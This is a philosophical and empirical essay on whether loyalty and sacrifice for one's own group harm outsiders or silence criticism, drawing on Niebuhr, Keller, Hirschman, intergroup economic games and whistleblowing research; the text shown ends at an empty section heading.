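The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Patriotism* (2009) describes what Stephen Nathanson called moderate patriotism, his reply to MacIntyre. Moderate patriots have a special concern for their own country but also care about foreigners. They support their country only when it meets certain standards, and will fight for it only as long as the war is just. Nathanson also objected that even if people owe their deepest loyalty to the group that taught them morality, that group may be a family, a town or a church rather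 than the nation.

In Cato Unbound (2008), the political theorist William Galston compared patriotism to his love for his son. He cherishes his son above other children because the boy is his. He argued that this would be wrong only if it made him indifferent to other children, for example if he voted against local property taxes once his son had left school. Galston thinks patriots care enough about their country to try to correct it.

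Whether conditional loyalty is still loyalty depends on the condition. A man who stays with his wife only until someone richer comes along is not loyal to her. But he is clearly loyal if he would nurse her through ten years of illness, even if he would refuse to help her poison her sister. Kleinig's test requires loyal people to stay when staying harms their own interests, but it doesn't require them to harm others. So Nathanson seems right that moderate patriotism is possible and counts as patriotism.

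Niebuhr could have accepted this, because he was describing how most patriots behave, while Nathanson describes how they ought to. MacIntyre's remarks about soldiers support Niebuhr. A country needs people in its armed forces who will risk their lives without first deciding for themselves whether a particular war is just, so governments have a reason to encourage unconditional loyalty. People may also stop placing conditions on their loyalty in a crisis, when Niebuhr thought devotion was strongest. In *A Critical Analysis of Patriotism As an Ethical Concept*, a Yale dissertation from the last year of the First World War, Reidenbach (1918) observed that patriotism turns into animosity when enemies threaten a country, but often goes into improvements at home when the country is prosperous.

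### Keller on patriots' beliefs

Moderate patriots also need accurate beliefs, because they cannot withhold support from an unjust war if they have convinced themselves that it is just. The philosopher Simon Keller argues that patriotism gives people a motive to deceive themselves in this way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy outlines Keller's argument. A woman can love her brother while thinking him a fool. Patriots, however, believe that their country has real merits, and cite these when someone asks why they are loyal. Yet their loyalty does not depend on those merits, because they would not transfer it to the country next door if that country turned out to be fairer and freer. So they have a motive to find merits in their own country whatever the evidence. They cannot admit this motive and remain patriots, so they have to hide it from themselves, which Keller calls bad faith.

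In Sardoč and Keller's interview *The trouble with patriotism*, Keller added that patriots resist evidence against their idealised picture of their country, and that he suspects patriotic love makes people play down their country's crimes. He would accept patriotism only if it were "ironic", meaning that people could set it aside when things became serious. Niebuhr would have doubted that they could, because he thought serious moments aroused patriotism.

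A patriot can reply that she is loyal because the country is her home, without making any claims about its merits. She may also admire what the country could become rather than what it has been, in which case it helps to see its past honestly. And some people respond to evidence. If a volunteer gives up his patriotism after watching his own side kill villagers, it would be strange to insist that he had never been a patriot.

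Keller has therefore shown that patriots often have a motive for bias, but not how strong the bias is. His argument still supplies what Niebuhr lacked, a reason why devotion should affect judgment as well as behaviour. It also suggests which members of an organisation are most at risk of bias. An accountant who would leave her charity tomorrow for a more effective one has little reason to deceive herself about it, and much less than a colleague who is attached to the charity because it is his.

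### Hirschman on why loyal people complain

The economist Albert Hirschman began by asking why Nigeria's railways did not improve despite competition from lorries, even for peanuts travelling some 800 miles to the coast. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he explained that dissatisfied customers can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). The customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries, so the railways lost their best critics. Because the state covered the railways' losses, these departures did not hurt them enough to force a change.

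Loyalty can keep such critics inside. Suppose a nurse thinks her hospital is getting worse, and another hospital nearby would pay her the same. Complaining would take up her evenings and would probably fail. She will move if she does not care which hospital she works for, but if leaving would pain her, it becomes worth staying to see whether complaining works. Hirschman thought loyalty was most useful when it looked least rational, because it matters most when a similar alternative is nearby.

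Hirschman's argument is the best answer to Niebuhr's claim that devotion silences criticism. Hirschman argues that people without devotion also fall silent, because they have left the group.

The mechanism has limits, several of which Hirschman described himself. Managers take complaints more seriously when they believe the person complaining may leave, so a nurse who would never leave is easy to ignore. Moderate attachment may therefore produce more effective protest than total devotion. People who endured a lot to join, such as a brutal initiation or years of training, may also refuse to notice that anything is wrong, although Hirschman expected them to protest more fiercely once they did.

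Managers can also tame their critics. Hirschman drew on accounts of officials in the Johnson administration who had doubts about the Vietnam War. Their colleagues treated them as the official dissenters, which eased the dissenters' consciences and made their objections predictable enough to discount. Such officials often stay because they think the policy would be worse without them. They are sometimes right, but an official can keep believing this however bad the policy becomes, and his reason for staying grows stronger as the policy gets worse.

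Niebuhr's best reply is that Hirschman mostly explained how organisations recover from a decline that their own customers or members feel. A railway that loses shipments of peanuts annoys the shippers, who are its customers. But a company that squeezes its suppliers may treat its staff very well, so they have nothing to complain about. Loyalty keeps the staff there and ready to speak up, but they will speak up for the suppliers only if they also care about them. Hirschman explains why loyal members criticise, but not why they would do so on behalf of outsiders. The same distinction applies to later findings on how often committed employees speak up.

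### When the sacrifice itself is the problem

Royce and Niebuhr both assumed there is something admirable in giving oneself to a group. The theologian Valerie Saiving questioned this in "The Human Situation: A Feminine View" (1960). She criticised Niebuhr's view that pride is the basic human sin and self-giving love its cure, which she thought described men's experience better than women's. A woman brought up to look after others is more likely to have too little self than too much. She may live entirely through other people's needs and never develop purposes or standards of her own, and sermons against pride will only make this worse.

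Saiving's argument also applies to loyalty, though she was not writing about patriotism. A secretary might spend every evening for twenty years working for a small charity, lose touch with her friends and be unable to say what she would want if it closed. The charity does good work and harms no outsiders. Niebuhr's argument about loyalty gives no reason to object, because no group egoism results. On Saiving's view, something has already gone wrong, even though nobody has misused the secretary's sacrifice.

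Niebuhr had a partial answer in *The Nature and Destiny of Man*, where he recognised that people also sin by escaping from their freedom and losing themselves in something else, although he gave pride far more attention.

Saiving's point also changes the explanation of why devoted members stop criticising their group. Niebuhr usually pictured someone whose fervour overrides their judgment, but the secretary may never have formed a settled judgment. She needs enough confidence to refuse, which critical loyalty also requires. She does not need more humility or wider sympathy, since asking her to care for outsiders as well would give her more people to serve.

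### What Niebuhr conceded

In *Moral Man and Immoral Society*, Niebuhr wrote that critical loyalty towards a community is "not impossible", though he thought it hard to achieve. He blamed a nation's freedom from moral restraint on the unqualified character of its citizens' devotion, so his argument, taken strictly, does not apply to Nathanson's moderate patriot.

Niebuhr also conceded that workers needed "emotionally potent oversimplifications" to win justice. He opened the book by attacking educators, Dewey among them, who hoped to settle social conflicts with the experimental spirit of science. He argued that workers would never win justice that way, because to have the energy to fight people much stronger than themselves, they would have to believe in their cause, and in its eventual victory, more firmly than any impartial science could justify. At the end of the book he repeated the point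 about the hope of perfect justice, which he considered a valuable but dangerous illusion.

So Niebuhr recommended to workers much the same bias that Keller condemns in patriots. This was consistent only if his real objection was to the effects of biased devotion in powerful groups. Believing too much in their union might get Ford's workers a fairer bargain, but when Britons believed too much in the Empire, they put less restraint on a government that already had the world's largest navy.

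That makes his argument much narrower, and more plausible, than its most quotable sentence. He warns against unqualified loyalty to groups that can already impose their will on others, not against loyalty as such.

A group may, however, be weak against one opponent and strong against another. Many American craft unions of Niebuhr's day used the same solidarity to resist much stronger employers and to keep black workers out of the trade. Weak groups can also become strong. The Communist movement Koestler joined claimed to speak for the powerless but already ruled the Soviet Union. Members' devotion does not automatically shrink as their group gains power, and they may still feel like underdogs long afterward. Niebuhr's exception for the weak therefore works only if some members keep enough judgment to notice when it no longer applies, so his argument depends on critical loyalty more than he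 admitted.

### Where the two sides disagree about facts

Niebuhr's critics can accept that devotion sometimes ends as he feared, and he accepted that it need not. What remains between them is mostly a matter of how often it happens and in what circumstances. Four questions could be settled by evidence, at least in principle:

1. Do outsiders suffer when people make sacrifices for their own group? Niebuhr expected them to, either because the group uses the sacrifice against them or because it absorbs help they would otherwise have received. Royce expected loyal people to make outsiders' lives better too.
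2. Do devoted members criticise their group less than other members do, especially on behalf of outsiders? Niebuhr and Keller give reasons to think so, and Hirschman gives reasons to think that devoted members criticise more, at least on their own behalf.
3. Why do members make the sacrifice? They may be generous, but they may also enjoy the group's prestige, want its money, fear their colleagues or, as Saiving suggests, be unable to refuse. Niebuhr's paradox needs a good deal of real generosity.
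4. Does the group behave better or worse overall because its members are devoted? Devotion could give a company two more honest critics and also two thousand more hours of work, and the company might ignore the critics and use the hours to drive a competitor out of business.

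## Does sacrifice for one's own group harm outsiders?

Niebuhr could not separate helping one's country from hurting another, because a soldier in a war does both at once. Psychologists have since separated them in small games played for money, where players can give something up for their group with or without hurting outsiders. Most players avoid hurting outsiders when they can help their group some other way, but many do it when there is no other way.

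### A game with two pools

*"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2008) introduced the most useful of these games. Six players form two groups of three. Each player has 10 tokens and can keep each one for 2 units of money or put it into one of two pools. A token in the first pool pays 1 unit to each member of the player's own group, including the player. A token in the second pool pays the same but also takes 1 unit from each member of the other group.

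| Effect of one token | Kept | First pool | Second pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the player | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| On the player's two partners together | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| On the three outsiders together | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| On everyone | +2 | +3 | 0 |

A player who uses the second pool loses 1 unit compared with keeping the token. The player's group gains 1 in total, but the outsiders lose 3, so the six players together lose 2. This is an example of Niebuhr's paradox, since the player makes a real sacrifice that benefits the group but reduces the total for all players.

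Suppose the second pool is the only one. Six players who care only about themselves will keep their tokens and finish with 20 units each. If the players instead care only about their own group, they will put in all their tokens. Each will then receive 30 units from their own side's tokens, lose 30 to the other side's, and finish with nothing, which leaves them poorer than the selfish players. A group that holds back alone does even worse, because its members finish with 20 minus 30, or −10 units.

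With both pools open, devoted players can do better than anyone, because if all six use the first pool, each finishes with 30. But a player who cared only about the group would have no reason to prefer the first pool, since both give the group the same amount. Players need at least a little regard for the outsiders to choose it reliably.

Most players seem to avoid harming outsiders when they can help their own group without doing so. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, summarise the original results. When players could give only to a pool that helped their group and harmed the other, they gave about 30 per cent of their endowment. When they could also give to a pool that helped their group harmlessly, they gave about 6 per cent to the harmful pool, and more in total. Players in later experiments behaved similarly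 over repeated rounds, even if they had first spent several rounds with only the harmful pool.

About four-fifths of the harm therefore disappeared once players had another way to help. Most players who used the harmful pool in the first version were probably not trying to hurt anyone, but they accepted that outsiders would be hurt. Some players did not accept this, which would explain why total giving rose when the harmless pool opened. Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues report the same reluctance in *Parochial Cooperation in Nested Intergroup Dilemmas Is Reduced When It Harms Out-Groups*, using a different game that also lets players help both groups at once.

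### Who chooses the pool

Players in this game decide what their sacrifice will do, whereas a recruit's government decides how to use his effort. Niebuhr's argument is largely about this transfer of control, so the 6 per cent figure is less relevant to it than it looks. The version with only the harmful pool is closer to a citizen's position once a war has started, when most ways of helping the country also help it fight. An experiment in which players gave first and a leader then picked the pool would be closer still.

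A company's staff are somewhere in between. An engineer who works weekends to improve a product seems to be contributing to the first pool. If her managers use the resulting lead to squeeze suppliers, she has contributed to the second pool without knowing it. Players in the experiments know beforehand what each choice will cost each outsider, but few employers give their staff that information.

The games differ from real organisations in other ways too. The players are usually strangers in groups of three, deciding once or a few times about modest sums. Their careers don't depend on the result, no colleague will reproach them for keeping their tokens, and they can't argue with their group or leave it. Hidden harm and pressure from colleagues should make real organisations treat outsiders worse than the players do, while courts, newspapers and the fear of losing customers should make them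 treat outsiders better. The percentages are therefore not estimates of how often companies or governments hurt people. The comparison between versions of the game is more informative, because it isolates what changes when a harmless way of helping the group becomes available.

### Fans and party supporters

People have little reason to be loyal to a group made up for an afternoon, so Weisel and Böhm ran the game online with 395 fans of four German football clubs. Each fan had €40 to keep or give away, and six fans drawn at random received real money according to their choices. The experimenters matched groups of fans with supporters of a bitter rival, of a club with no special rivalry, or of their own club.

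They also added a version in which the second pool helped outsiders instead of hurting them, at no extra cost to the giver or the giver's group. A fan could then harm the other side only by withholding a benefit that was free to give.

The fans were more generous to their group than the earlier players, and more willing to harm outsiders. With only the harmful pool available, 58 per cent gave up their money. When they could choose between a harmless and a harmful pool, 56 per cent used the harmless one and 23 per cent the harmful one, several times the earlier rate of harm. This increase supports Niebuhr less than it appears to, because club loyalty can hardly explain it. Fans used the harmful pool about as readily against supporters of their own club as against the rival they hated most. Some may simply have wanted to win, or may have misread the rules.

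Rivalry did matter when fans could withhold help. Of those facing their club's bitter rival, 60 per cent gave up €40 for their own group in a way that left the other side with nothing, although helping both groups would have cost them no more.

In a second experiment, with 1,550 students who supported Germany's mainstream parties, 36 per cent gave when the only pool harmed the other side, and 68 per cent gave when they had another choice. When students faced supporters of the NPD, a far-right party that most of them considered immoral, about half of those who gave anything chose to harm the other side even though they could have avoided it. In the version where helping the other side was free, 85 per cent of the givers withheld help.

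These students may not have been acting egoistically on their party's behalf. Someone who declines to give money to far-right activists may be following their conscience, and might do the same if they belonged to no party. Still, Koestler's point about outrage applies, because people who believe the other side is wicked can harm it without feeling selfish. Most real groups in serious conflict believe this about each other, sometimes mistakenly.

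Even quite hostile people often held back from harming outsiders. They withheld help much more easily, perhaps because that feels less like doing something.

### Are generous people harder on outsiders?

Niebuhr's claim is about unselfish members, and averages do not show whether the players who gave most to their own side were also the ones who harmed the other side. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, measured two traits separately in five studies with 1,121 people. The first was how much of their own money people would give up for another member of their group. The second was partiality, or how far people favoured an insider over an outsider when dividing money between them, with nothing at stake for themselves.

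The second measure avoids a problem in earlier research, where a selfish person who gave nothing to insiders or outsiders looked impartial. It takes the person's own money out of the decision, which shows whom they would favour if doing so cost them nothing.

In one of the studies, 193 fans of Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04 played the version with only the harmful pool. Among equally partial fans, the more generous ones paid more into it, as Niebuhr predicted. Fans who were more partial also paid in more.

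In another study, 425 American Democrats and Republicans played with both pools. Generosity still went with slightly more use of the harmful pool (a coefficient of 0.02), but with much more use of the harmless one (0.08). The 0.02 compares people who are equally partial, but generous people were less partial than others (generosity and even-handedness had a correlation of 0.54). If the two scores vary by about the same amount, this lowers the 0.02 by roughly 0.03 times 0.54, or 0.016, which leaves almost nothing. The same rough calculation for the football fans lowers their coefficient from 0.08 to about 0.05. So generous people seem to do more harm than others when harm is the only way to help their side, and hardly any more when it isn't.

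*Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup, 2025) seems at first to contradict this. The researchers sorted 1,850 people into arbitrary teams after a colour-identification task and had them compete with a member of the other team for a bonus. The participants then made 58 choices between keeping more for themselves and giving up a little so that another player gained more. Their odds of choosing generously were about 4.6 times higher when the other player was a teammate. At that ratio, someone who chose generously 20 per cent of the time with outsiders would do so about 53 per cent of the time with teammates. The difference appeared in every country and was larger among people who were generous in general.

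Here, though, the participants' own money was at stake each time, so selfish participants had little chance to discriminate. That probably explains much of the disagreement with Böhm and colleagues. An outsider would usually do better with a generous player than a selfish one, even if the generous player prefers teammates.

*An experiment on individual 'parochial altruism'* (2015) found no connection between altruism and hostility to outsiders. It also criticises earlier experiments that some researchers took as evidence of a connection. In those experiments, people who cooperated in one game went on to pay more into their group's fund for a contest with another group. But a contest fund is a shared good like any other, and cooperative people contribute to shared goods, so they may have contributed without feeling any hostility to the other group.

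This is a fair criticism of those researchers, but if anything it supports Niebuhr's argument, which depends on patriots paying for the war whether or not they hate foreigners. Cooperative people apparently pay for contests between groups for much the same reason that they pay for public goods such as street lighting.

### Generosity that stops at the edge of the group

Many groups that people are loyal to are part of larger ones. A nurse belongs to a ward, a hospital and a health service, and an extra hour for the ward may be an hour lost to the hospital. Wit and Kerr (2002), in *"Me versus just us versus us all" categorization and cooperation*, reproduced this situation with six people who formed two subgroups and one larger collective. Participants gave more to whichever level the experimenters had led them to think about.

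People gave least to the collective when they thought of themselves as two subgroups, less even than when they thought of themselves as six separate individuals. Thinking about the subgroup therefore reduced giving to the common good more than thinking about oneself did. This is good evidence for Niebuhr's idea that a narrower loyalty diverts help from the larger group.

But the effect was easy to weaken. Participants went back to giving to the collective when they came to see the members of either subgroup as individuals, or when another category cut across the two subgroups. In the hospital, a nurse who meets nurses from other wards at a training course has a second way to group her colleagues, so the division between wards matters less. If a few minutes of instruction can shift people's giving in both directions, their giving probably reflects what they are attending to at that moment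 more than deep devotion.

Nancy Buchan and colleagues extended the nested design across borders in *Globalization and human cooperation* (2009). They gave each participant in Argentina, Iran, Italy, Russia, South Africa and the United States ten tokens worth 50 cents each. Participants could keep a token, put it in a local account shared with three people from their own area, or put it in a world account shared by twelve people, eight of them in other countries. The experimenters doubled the tokens in the local account and tripled those in the world account, then divided each account equally among its members.

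A token in the local account was therefore worth 2 tokens to the four local people and nothing to the foreigners. In the world account it was worth 1 to the local people and 2 to the foreigners. Choosing the local account was generous to one's neighbours, but each token put there left the foreigners without 2 tokens they could have had.

People from more globalised countries, and people with more international connections in their own lives, gave more to the world account. Buchan and colleagues saw this as a reason for optimism about cooperation on problems such as climate change. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, in Cognition and Culture's *The future of human cooperation*, called the result "minuscule evidence" on so large a question. It is also hard to tell whether foreign contacts make people more generous to foreigners or people who already like foreigners seek out such contacts.

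The largest study of national favouritism gives a better idea of how strong it is. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) recruited 18,411 people in countries that hold about 73 per cent of the world's population. Each participant decided twelve times how much of a 10-unit endowment to send to a partner, who would receive double the amount. Partners were compatriots, foreigners or people of unknown nationality.

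In all 42 countries, people sent more to compatriots than to everyone else, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. It averaged 0.22 standard deviations. If the amounts followed a bell curve, a typical gift to a compatriot would be larger than about 59 per cent of gifts to everyone else, compared with 50 per cent if there were no favouritism. The difference ranged from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela, but people within a country differed from one another far more than countries did. Neither the rule of law nor religion predicted which countries showed more favouritism. Favouritism was no weaker when decisions stayed private, which suggests that people were not favouring compatriots to look good.

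Most of the money was hypothetical. This probably doesn't matter much, since Romano and colleagues paid some participants in Brazil, India and Poland and found the same favouritism.

National favouritism is as widespread as Niebuhr supposed, but these results also give his critics some support. Participants sent an average of about 41 per cent of what they had, and sent foreigners only a little less than compatriots. They showed favouritism by treating compatriots better, not by treating foreigners worse. If concern rarely extends beyond the nation, as Niebuhr thought, it is not because people lack goodwill towards an individual foreigner.

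His view was about devotion, however, and sending 4 units to a partner in another country takes very little of it. No one in the study had to choose between their children's school and one abroad. Players also had no way to hurt their partners, so the game could not have shown whether they wanted to.

People do not automatically favour their own group, even when they belong to it in real life. *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups* (2025) reports an experiment in a mentoring programme with several centres. Of the participants, 68 per cent treated people from their own centre and another centre alike, 16 per cent favoured their own centre, and 16 per cent favoured the other. In some ways, such a centre resembles an employer more closely than a nation does. But the centres may have meant little to participants, in which case the result shows only that membership without attachment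 has no effect.

### How altruism and hostility could evolve together

The experiments suggest that generosity towards insiders and hostility to outsiders are separate traits. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, proposed a reason why the two might have become common together. In their computer model of prehistoric foragers, each individual is either altruistic or not, and either hostile to other groups ("parochial") or tolerant. Only individuals who are both altruistic and parochial fight, because the others either tolerate outsiders or will not risk their lives for the group.

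An altruist contributes 0.01 units to a common fund, which creates 0.02 units of benefit, but it shares that benefit with 25 others and gets back less than a tenth of what it gave. A parochial individual misses the gains from peaceful dealings with other groups that are tolerant. Within any one group, selfish and tolerant individuals therefore have the most children.

War can reverse this. In each generation the groups meet in pairs. Suppose 50 per cent of group A are fighters and 40 per cent are tolerant, while 30 per cent of group B are fighters and 60 per cent are tolerant.

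1. The meeting is peaceful only with probability 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 per cent, and otherwise hostile.
2. A hostile meeting becomes a war with a probability equal to the difference in the share of fighters, here 20 per cent. Evenly matched groups tend to avoid fighting.
3. If there is a war, A wins with a probability of 60 per cent, and otherwise they draw. On both sides, 14 per cent of the fighters die.
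4. If A wins, everyone left in B has a 50 per cent chance of being killed, and A's children take the places of B's dead.

*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) simulates 20 groups of 26 individuals over 50,000 generations. All the individuals are selfish and tolerant at the start. Every generation, a quarter of each group moves to another group, and random mutations keep reintroducing the missing types.

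The population is usually either peaceful or warlike. When it is peaceful, about 4 per cent of individuals are fighters, 24 per cent of meetings are hostile, and most people are tolerant and selfish. When it is warlike, two-thirds are fighters and three-quarters of meetings are hostile. War then kills 3.6 per cent of the population per generation, less than a third of what the archaeological and ethnographic evidence suggests. The population can change from peaceful to warlike in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

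In Choi and Bowles's model, tolerant altruists, the people Royce hoped for, are never common. This counts against Niebuhr's critics less than it seems to, because it follows largely from an assumption. Choi and Bowles fixed the size of each group, so a generous group that lives in peace cannot grow faster than a selfish one. They did this to make it hard for altruism to evolve, so that the model would not overstate the effect of war. But it also means that generosity can hardly spread except by conquest. A model in which generous, peaceful groups had more surviving children might give a different result.

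Choi and Bowles acknowledged that they had no evidence that genes for these traits exist, and wrote that teaching and socialisation can redirect or override hostility to outsiders. Böhm and colleagues report that most scholars now find the genetic interpretation implausible. They think it may still be worth testing a cultural interpretation, in which experience of conflict changes people's preferences within a lifetime or a few generations. If so, people exposed to conflict should become both more altruistic towards insiders and more hostile to outsiders.

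Researchers tested this among the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, who often fight neighbouring peoples. Of the 61 participants living near the border, 54 per cent had recently been involved in violence, compared with 16 per cent of the 50 who lived several days' walk inland. The border people were more generous to other Nyangatom than the inland people were, by 0.40 standard deviations. They were no more partial against the enemy group, but 100 of the 111 participants fell into the same moderately partial category, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

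The opposite happened with 236 Americans, who made choices about the two groups they saw as most in conflict and the two they saw as least in conflict. The list they chose from included Christians and Muslims, and meat-eaters and vegetarians. They were slightly more partial when they saw more conflict, by 0.14 standard deviations, but no more generous to their own side. The same person was also partial against one set of outsiders and fair to another. The model does not allow for this, because its individuals are hostile either to all outsiders or to none.

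So the two traits can occur together without one causing the other. If so, a group could in principle encourage generosity among its members without encouraging hostility to outsiders. But neither comparison was a true experiment, and people who were already more generous may have chosen to live near the border.

### Greed on the group's behalf

Some of what looks like sacrifice for a group may be ordinary greed that people excuse as serving the group. *Beyond the Group Mind*, by Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, reviewed 130 comparisons of how individuals and groups play the same kinds of game. Players could cooperate for a moderate gain or try to take advantage of the other side. Groups were generally more competitive, which the review attributes to greater greed and to greater fear, since people expect another group to cheat them. These two motives fit the results better than the idea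 that discussion merely helps groups understand the game.

A group that attacks because it expects an attack may not be egoistic at all, and its members need no excuse for acting out of fear. Greed is harder to admit to, but belonging to a group gives people an excuse for it. A woman selling her own car might tell the buyer about the faulty gearbox. If she owns the car with two friends, she may keep quiet and tell herself that she is protecting their share of the money, though she also gets a third of the extra money herself.

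Her behaviour is nearly the reverse of Niebuhr's paradox, since she has a selfish motive that she can present, perhaps even to herself, as unselfish. Asking her to think more of others would only strengthen her excuse.

Groups could also be greedier because their members encourage one another, even if none of them feels generous. In *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity*, Pinter, Insko and colleagues came closer to isolating the sense of duty to the group by studying leaders who made decisions for their group. Leaders who had to answer to their members were more competitive than people playing for themselves. In a second experiment, guilt-prone leaders who did not have to answer to anyone were no more competitive than individuals.

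The leaders seem to have had scruples that they set aside when their members were going to judge them. Such accountability often protects members from bad leadership, but the outsiders in these games had no say in the judging, and they did better against leaders who had scruples and did not have to please anyone.

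## Does attachment to an organisation silence its members?

Members who judge their leaders can restrain them by objecting when the group does wrong, but Niebuhr thought devotion could keep members from doing so. Studies of employees support him best when the wrongdoer is someone close to the employee, but they support his critics when members think the group is damaging itself.

### Wrongdoing to help an employer

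A saleswoman who hides a fault from a customer to help her firm meet its quarterly target takes nothing from the firm and may risk her job for it. Umphress and Bingham (2011), in *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons*, call this "unethical pro-organizational behavior", meaning wrongdoing by employees that is meant to benefit their organisation, its members or both. The term excludes fiddling one's expenses and unknowingly selling a faulty product.

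Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, studied whether unethical behaviour on an employer's behalf goes with identification, the feeling that the employer is part of who one is. In two anonymous field surveys, hundreds of workers rated how far they agreed with six statements, such as that they would misrepresent the truth to make their organisation look good.

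BYU's *Why employees do bad things for companies they love* reports that, to the researchers' surprise, identifying strongly with an employer was not enough on its own to predict misconduct on its behalf. It predicted misconduct when employees also believed strongly in reciprocity, the idea that they should repay an employer who treats them well.

Reciprocity makes the result harder to use as evidence for Niebuhr's paradox. Umphress and colleagues suggest that these employees may expect a reward later, in which case the saleswoman is acting in her own interest rather than making a sacrifice. But people also repay kindness simply out of gratitude. A study of employees about to retire might separate the two motives, since they have little to gain from pleasing the firm.

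Many more surveys followed. In *Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior Across the Cultures*, Mishra, Sharma and Verma (2024) used 91 articles covering 36,664 people in 16 countries to examine whether the causes of this behaviour vary with national culture. In *Exploring the antecedents of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB)*, Luan, Zhao and colleagues pooled 67 samples with 20,957 people and listed identification among the factors linked to such behaviour, alongside moral disengagement, the habit of talking oneself out of one's own standards.

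None of this shows that unselfish devotion produces the misconduct. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, another meta-analysis, cites recent evidence suggesting that self-interest may matter more than most researchers had assumed. They had thought that employees do wrong mainly for their employer's sake, and so expected selfish employees to do it less. Employees may also be copying or obeying their managers, an explanation that Harun and Taib (2026) examined by pooling research on unethical leadership.

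The questionnaire also measures people's willingness to do wrong themselves, not their silence about wrongdoing by others. Research on whistleblowing is closer to Niebuhr's concern.

### Fairness and loyalty

In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) argue that a potential whistleblower has to choose between fairness, which requires treating everyone equally, and loyalty, which requires favouring one's own side. They asked 83 people about seven offences, from taking a dollar out of a tip jar to stabbing a shopkeeper to death. Average willingness to report the offender, on a seven-point scale, fell from 5.32 for a stranger to 4.27 for a close relative.

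People who ranked fairness above loyalty were more willing to report in general, but the correlation was modest, at 0.28. Someone in the top half for preferring fairness would have roughly a 59 per cent chance of being in the top half for willingness to report, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

Two of the three measures made participants choose between loyalty and fairness, so the correlation does not show that loyalty silences people. When Waytz and colleagues looked at separate ratings of the two values, neither predicted reporting. A person who cares a lot about both may therefore be no less likely to report than someone who cares little about either.

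The experiments by Waytz and colleagues are more informative. In one, 142 people wrote short essays on why it is more important to be just than loyal, or the reverse, and then answered the same questions about offenders. Those who wrote in favour of justice were more willing to report them (4.98 to 4.47). The difference was large for a close relative (4.44 to 3.56) and negligible for a stranger (5.48 to 5.37). When they repeated the experiment with 151 people, the overall difference was smaller but the pattern was the same.

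Participants therefore seem to invoke loyalty to protect particular people they know and love. These results don't show whether an employer is more like a brother or a stranger.

Waytz and colleagues also asked 135 people to recall a real occasion when they had or had not reported someone. Of those who had reported someone, 72 per cent gave fairness as a reason, compared with 5 per cent of those who had not. Loyalty was a reason for 23 per cent of those who had reported someone and 49 per cent of those who had not. However, people who stayed silent may have cited loyalty afterwards because it sounded better than fear or indifference.

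In the last experiment, 157 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, had a chance to report someone they believed to be another worker. They first wrote about the importance of either fairness or loyalty among workers there, then saw sloppy work by that person. The experimenters asked them whether the person had broken the rules and should lose access to future studies. Those who had written about fairness were harsher, averaging 4.36 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.72 for those who had written about loyalty.

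In this case, however, the loyal choice protected a worker from the people who hired him and hardly hurt anyone else. Niebuhr defended solidarity among workers and might have approved.

Loyalty affects whether children as young as five report wrongdoing. In *The Whistleblower's Dilemma in Young Children*, Misch, Over and Carpenter (2018) had 96 five-year-olds watch puppets from their own group or another group do something wrong. They concluded that loyalty can outweigh other moral concerns.

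### What federal employees reported

In 2010, 42,020 US federal employees answered a government survey about their work, and 3,770 of them had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) compared the 1,764 who had told someone with the authority to act with the 1,312 who had not reported it. It left out people who had told only friends, relatives or colleagues.

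Dungan and colleagues found that each additional point on a five-point scale of concern for others multiplied the odds of reporting wrongdoing by 1.32, while each additional point on a four-point scale of loyalty multiplied them by 0.88. Since 57 per cent of the people they compared had reported, one more point of concern for others would raise a typical employee's chance of reporting to about 64 per cent, and one more point of loyalty would lower it to about 54 per cent. The effect of loyalty was therefore small, and it became only marginally significant when the researchers took into account how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost.

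The word "loyalty" is also misleading, because the scale measured how much people would worry that reporting might get someone into trouble, damage their agency's reputation, spoil their relationships with colleagues or make them look disloyal. Someone who dislikes the agency and has no friends there may still worry about looking disloyal.

The other scale included a statement much closer to Niebuhr's idea of devotion, which asked whether employees were prepared to make "enormous sacrifices for the good of the agency". Their answers correlated with those about serving the public and defending other people's rights, so Dungan and colleagues counted it as part of concern for others, which predicted more reporting.

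Dungan and colleagues point out that "the good of the agency" could refer to loyalty or to a greater good. In an agency that inspects meat or pays pensions, people may see little difference between serving the agency and serving the public. The statement might mean something else at a tobacco company. But among these employees, those more willing to make sacrifices for the organisation do not seem to have been more likely to stay silent.

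Fear does not explain the silence well either. Employees who worried more about retaliation, such as losing a promotion, said they would be less likely to report a hypothetical wrong. But after allowing for the other factors, this fear did not predict who had reported a real one. However, people who thought it more important that whistleblowers have anonymity and protection were less likely to have reported. This mixed evidence also relies on people's descriptions of their own motives.

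Those who kept quiet might also have exaggerated their loyalty afterwards to excuse themselves. In a second study, Dungan and colleagues asked 150 workers about their values before mentioning whistleblowing, and found the same pattern in what the workers said they would do. But when the workers ranked 14 possible influences on whistleblowing by how much they expected each to matter, they put concern for others ninth and loyalty eleventh.

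About 60 per cent of the wrongdoing the federal employees had seen was waste, and only 4 per cent was a danger to public health or safety. Most cases hurt the agency's own budget, and taxpayers through it, whereas Niebuhr was concerned with harm that benefits the group.

### Close teams

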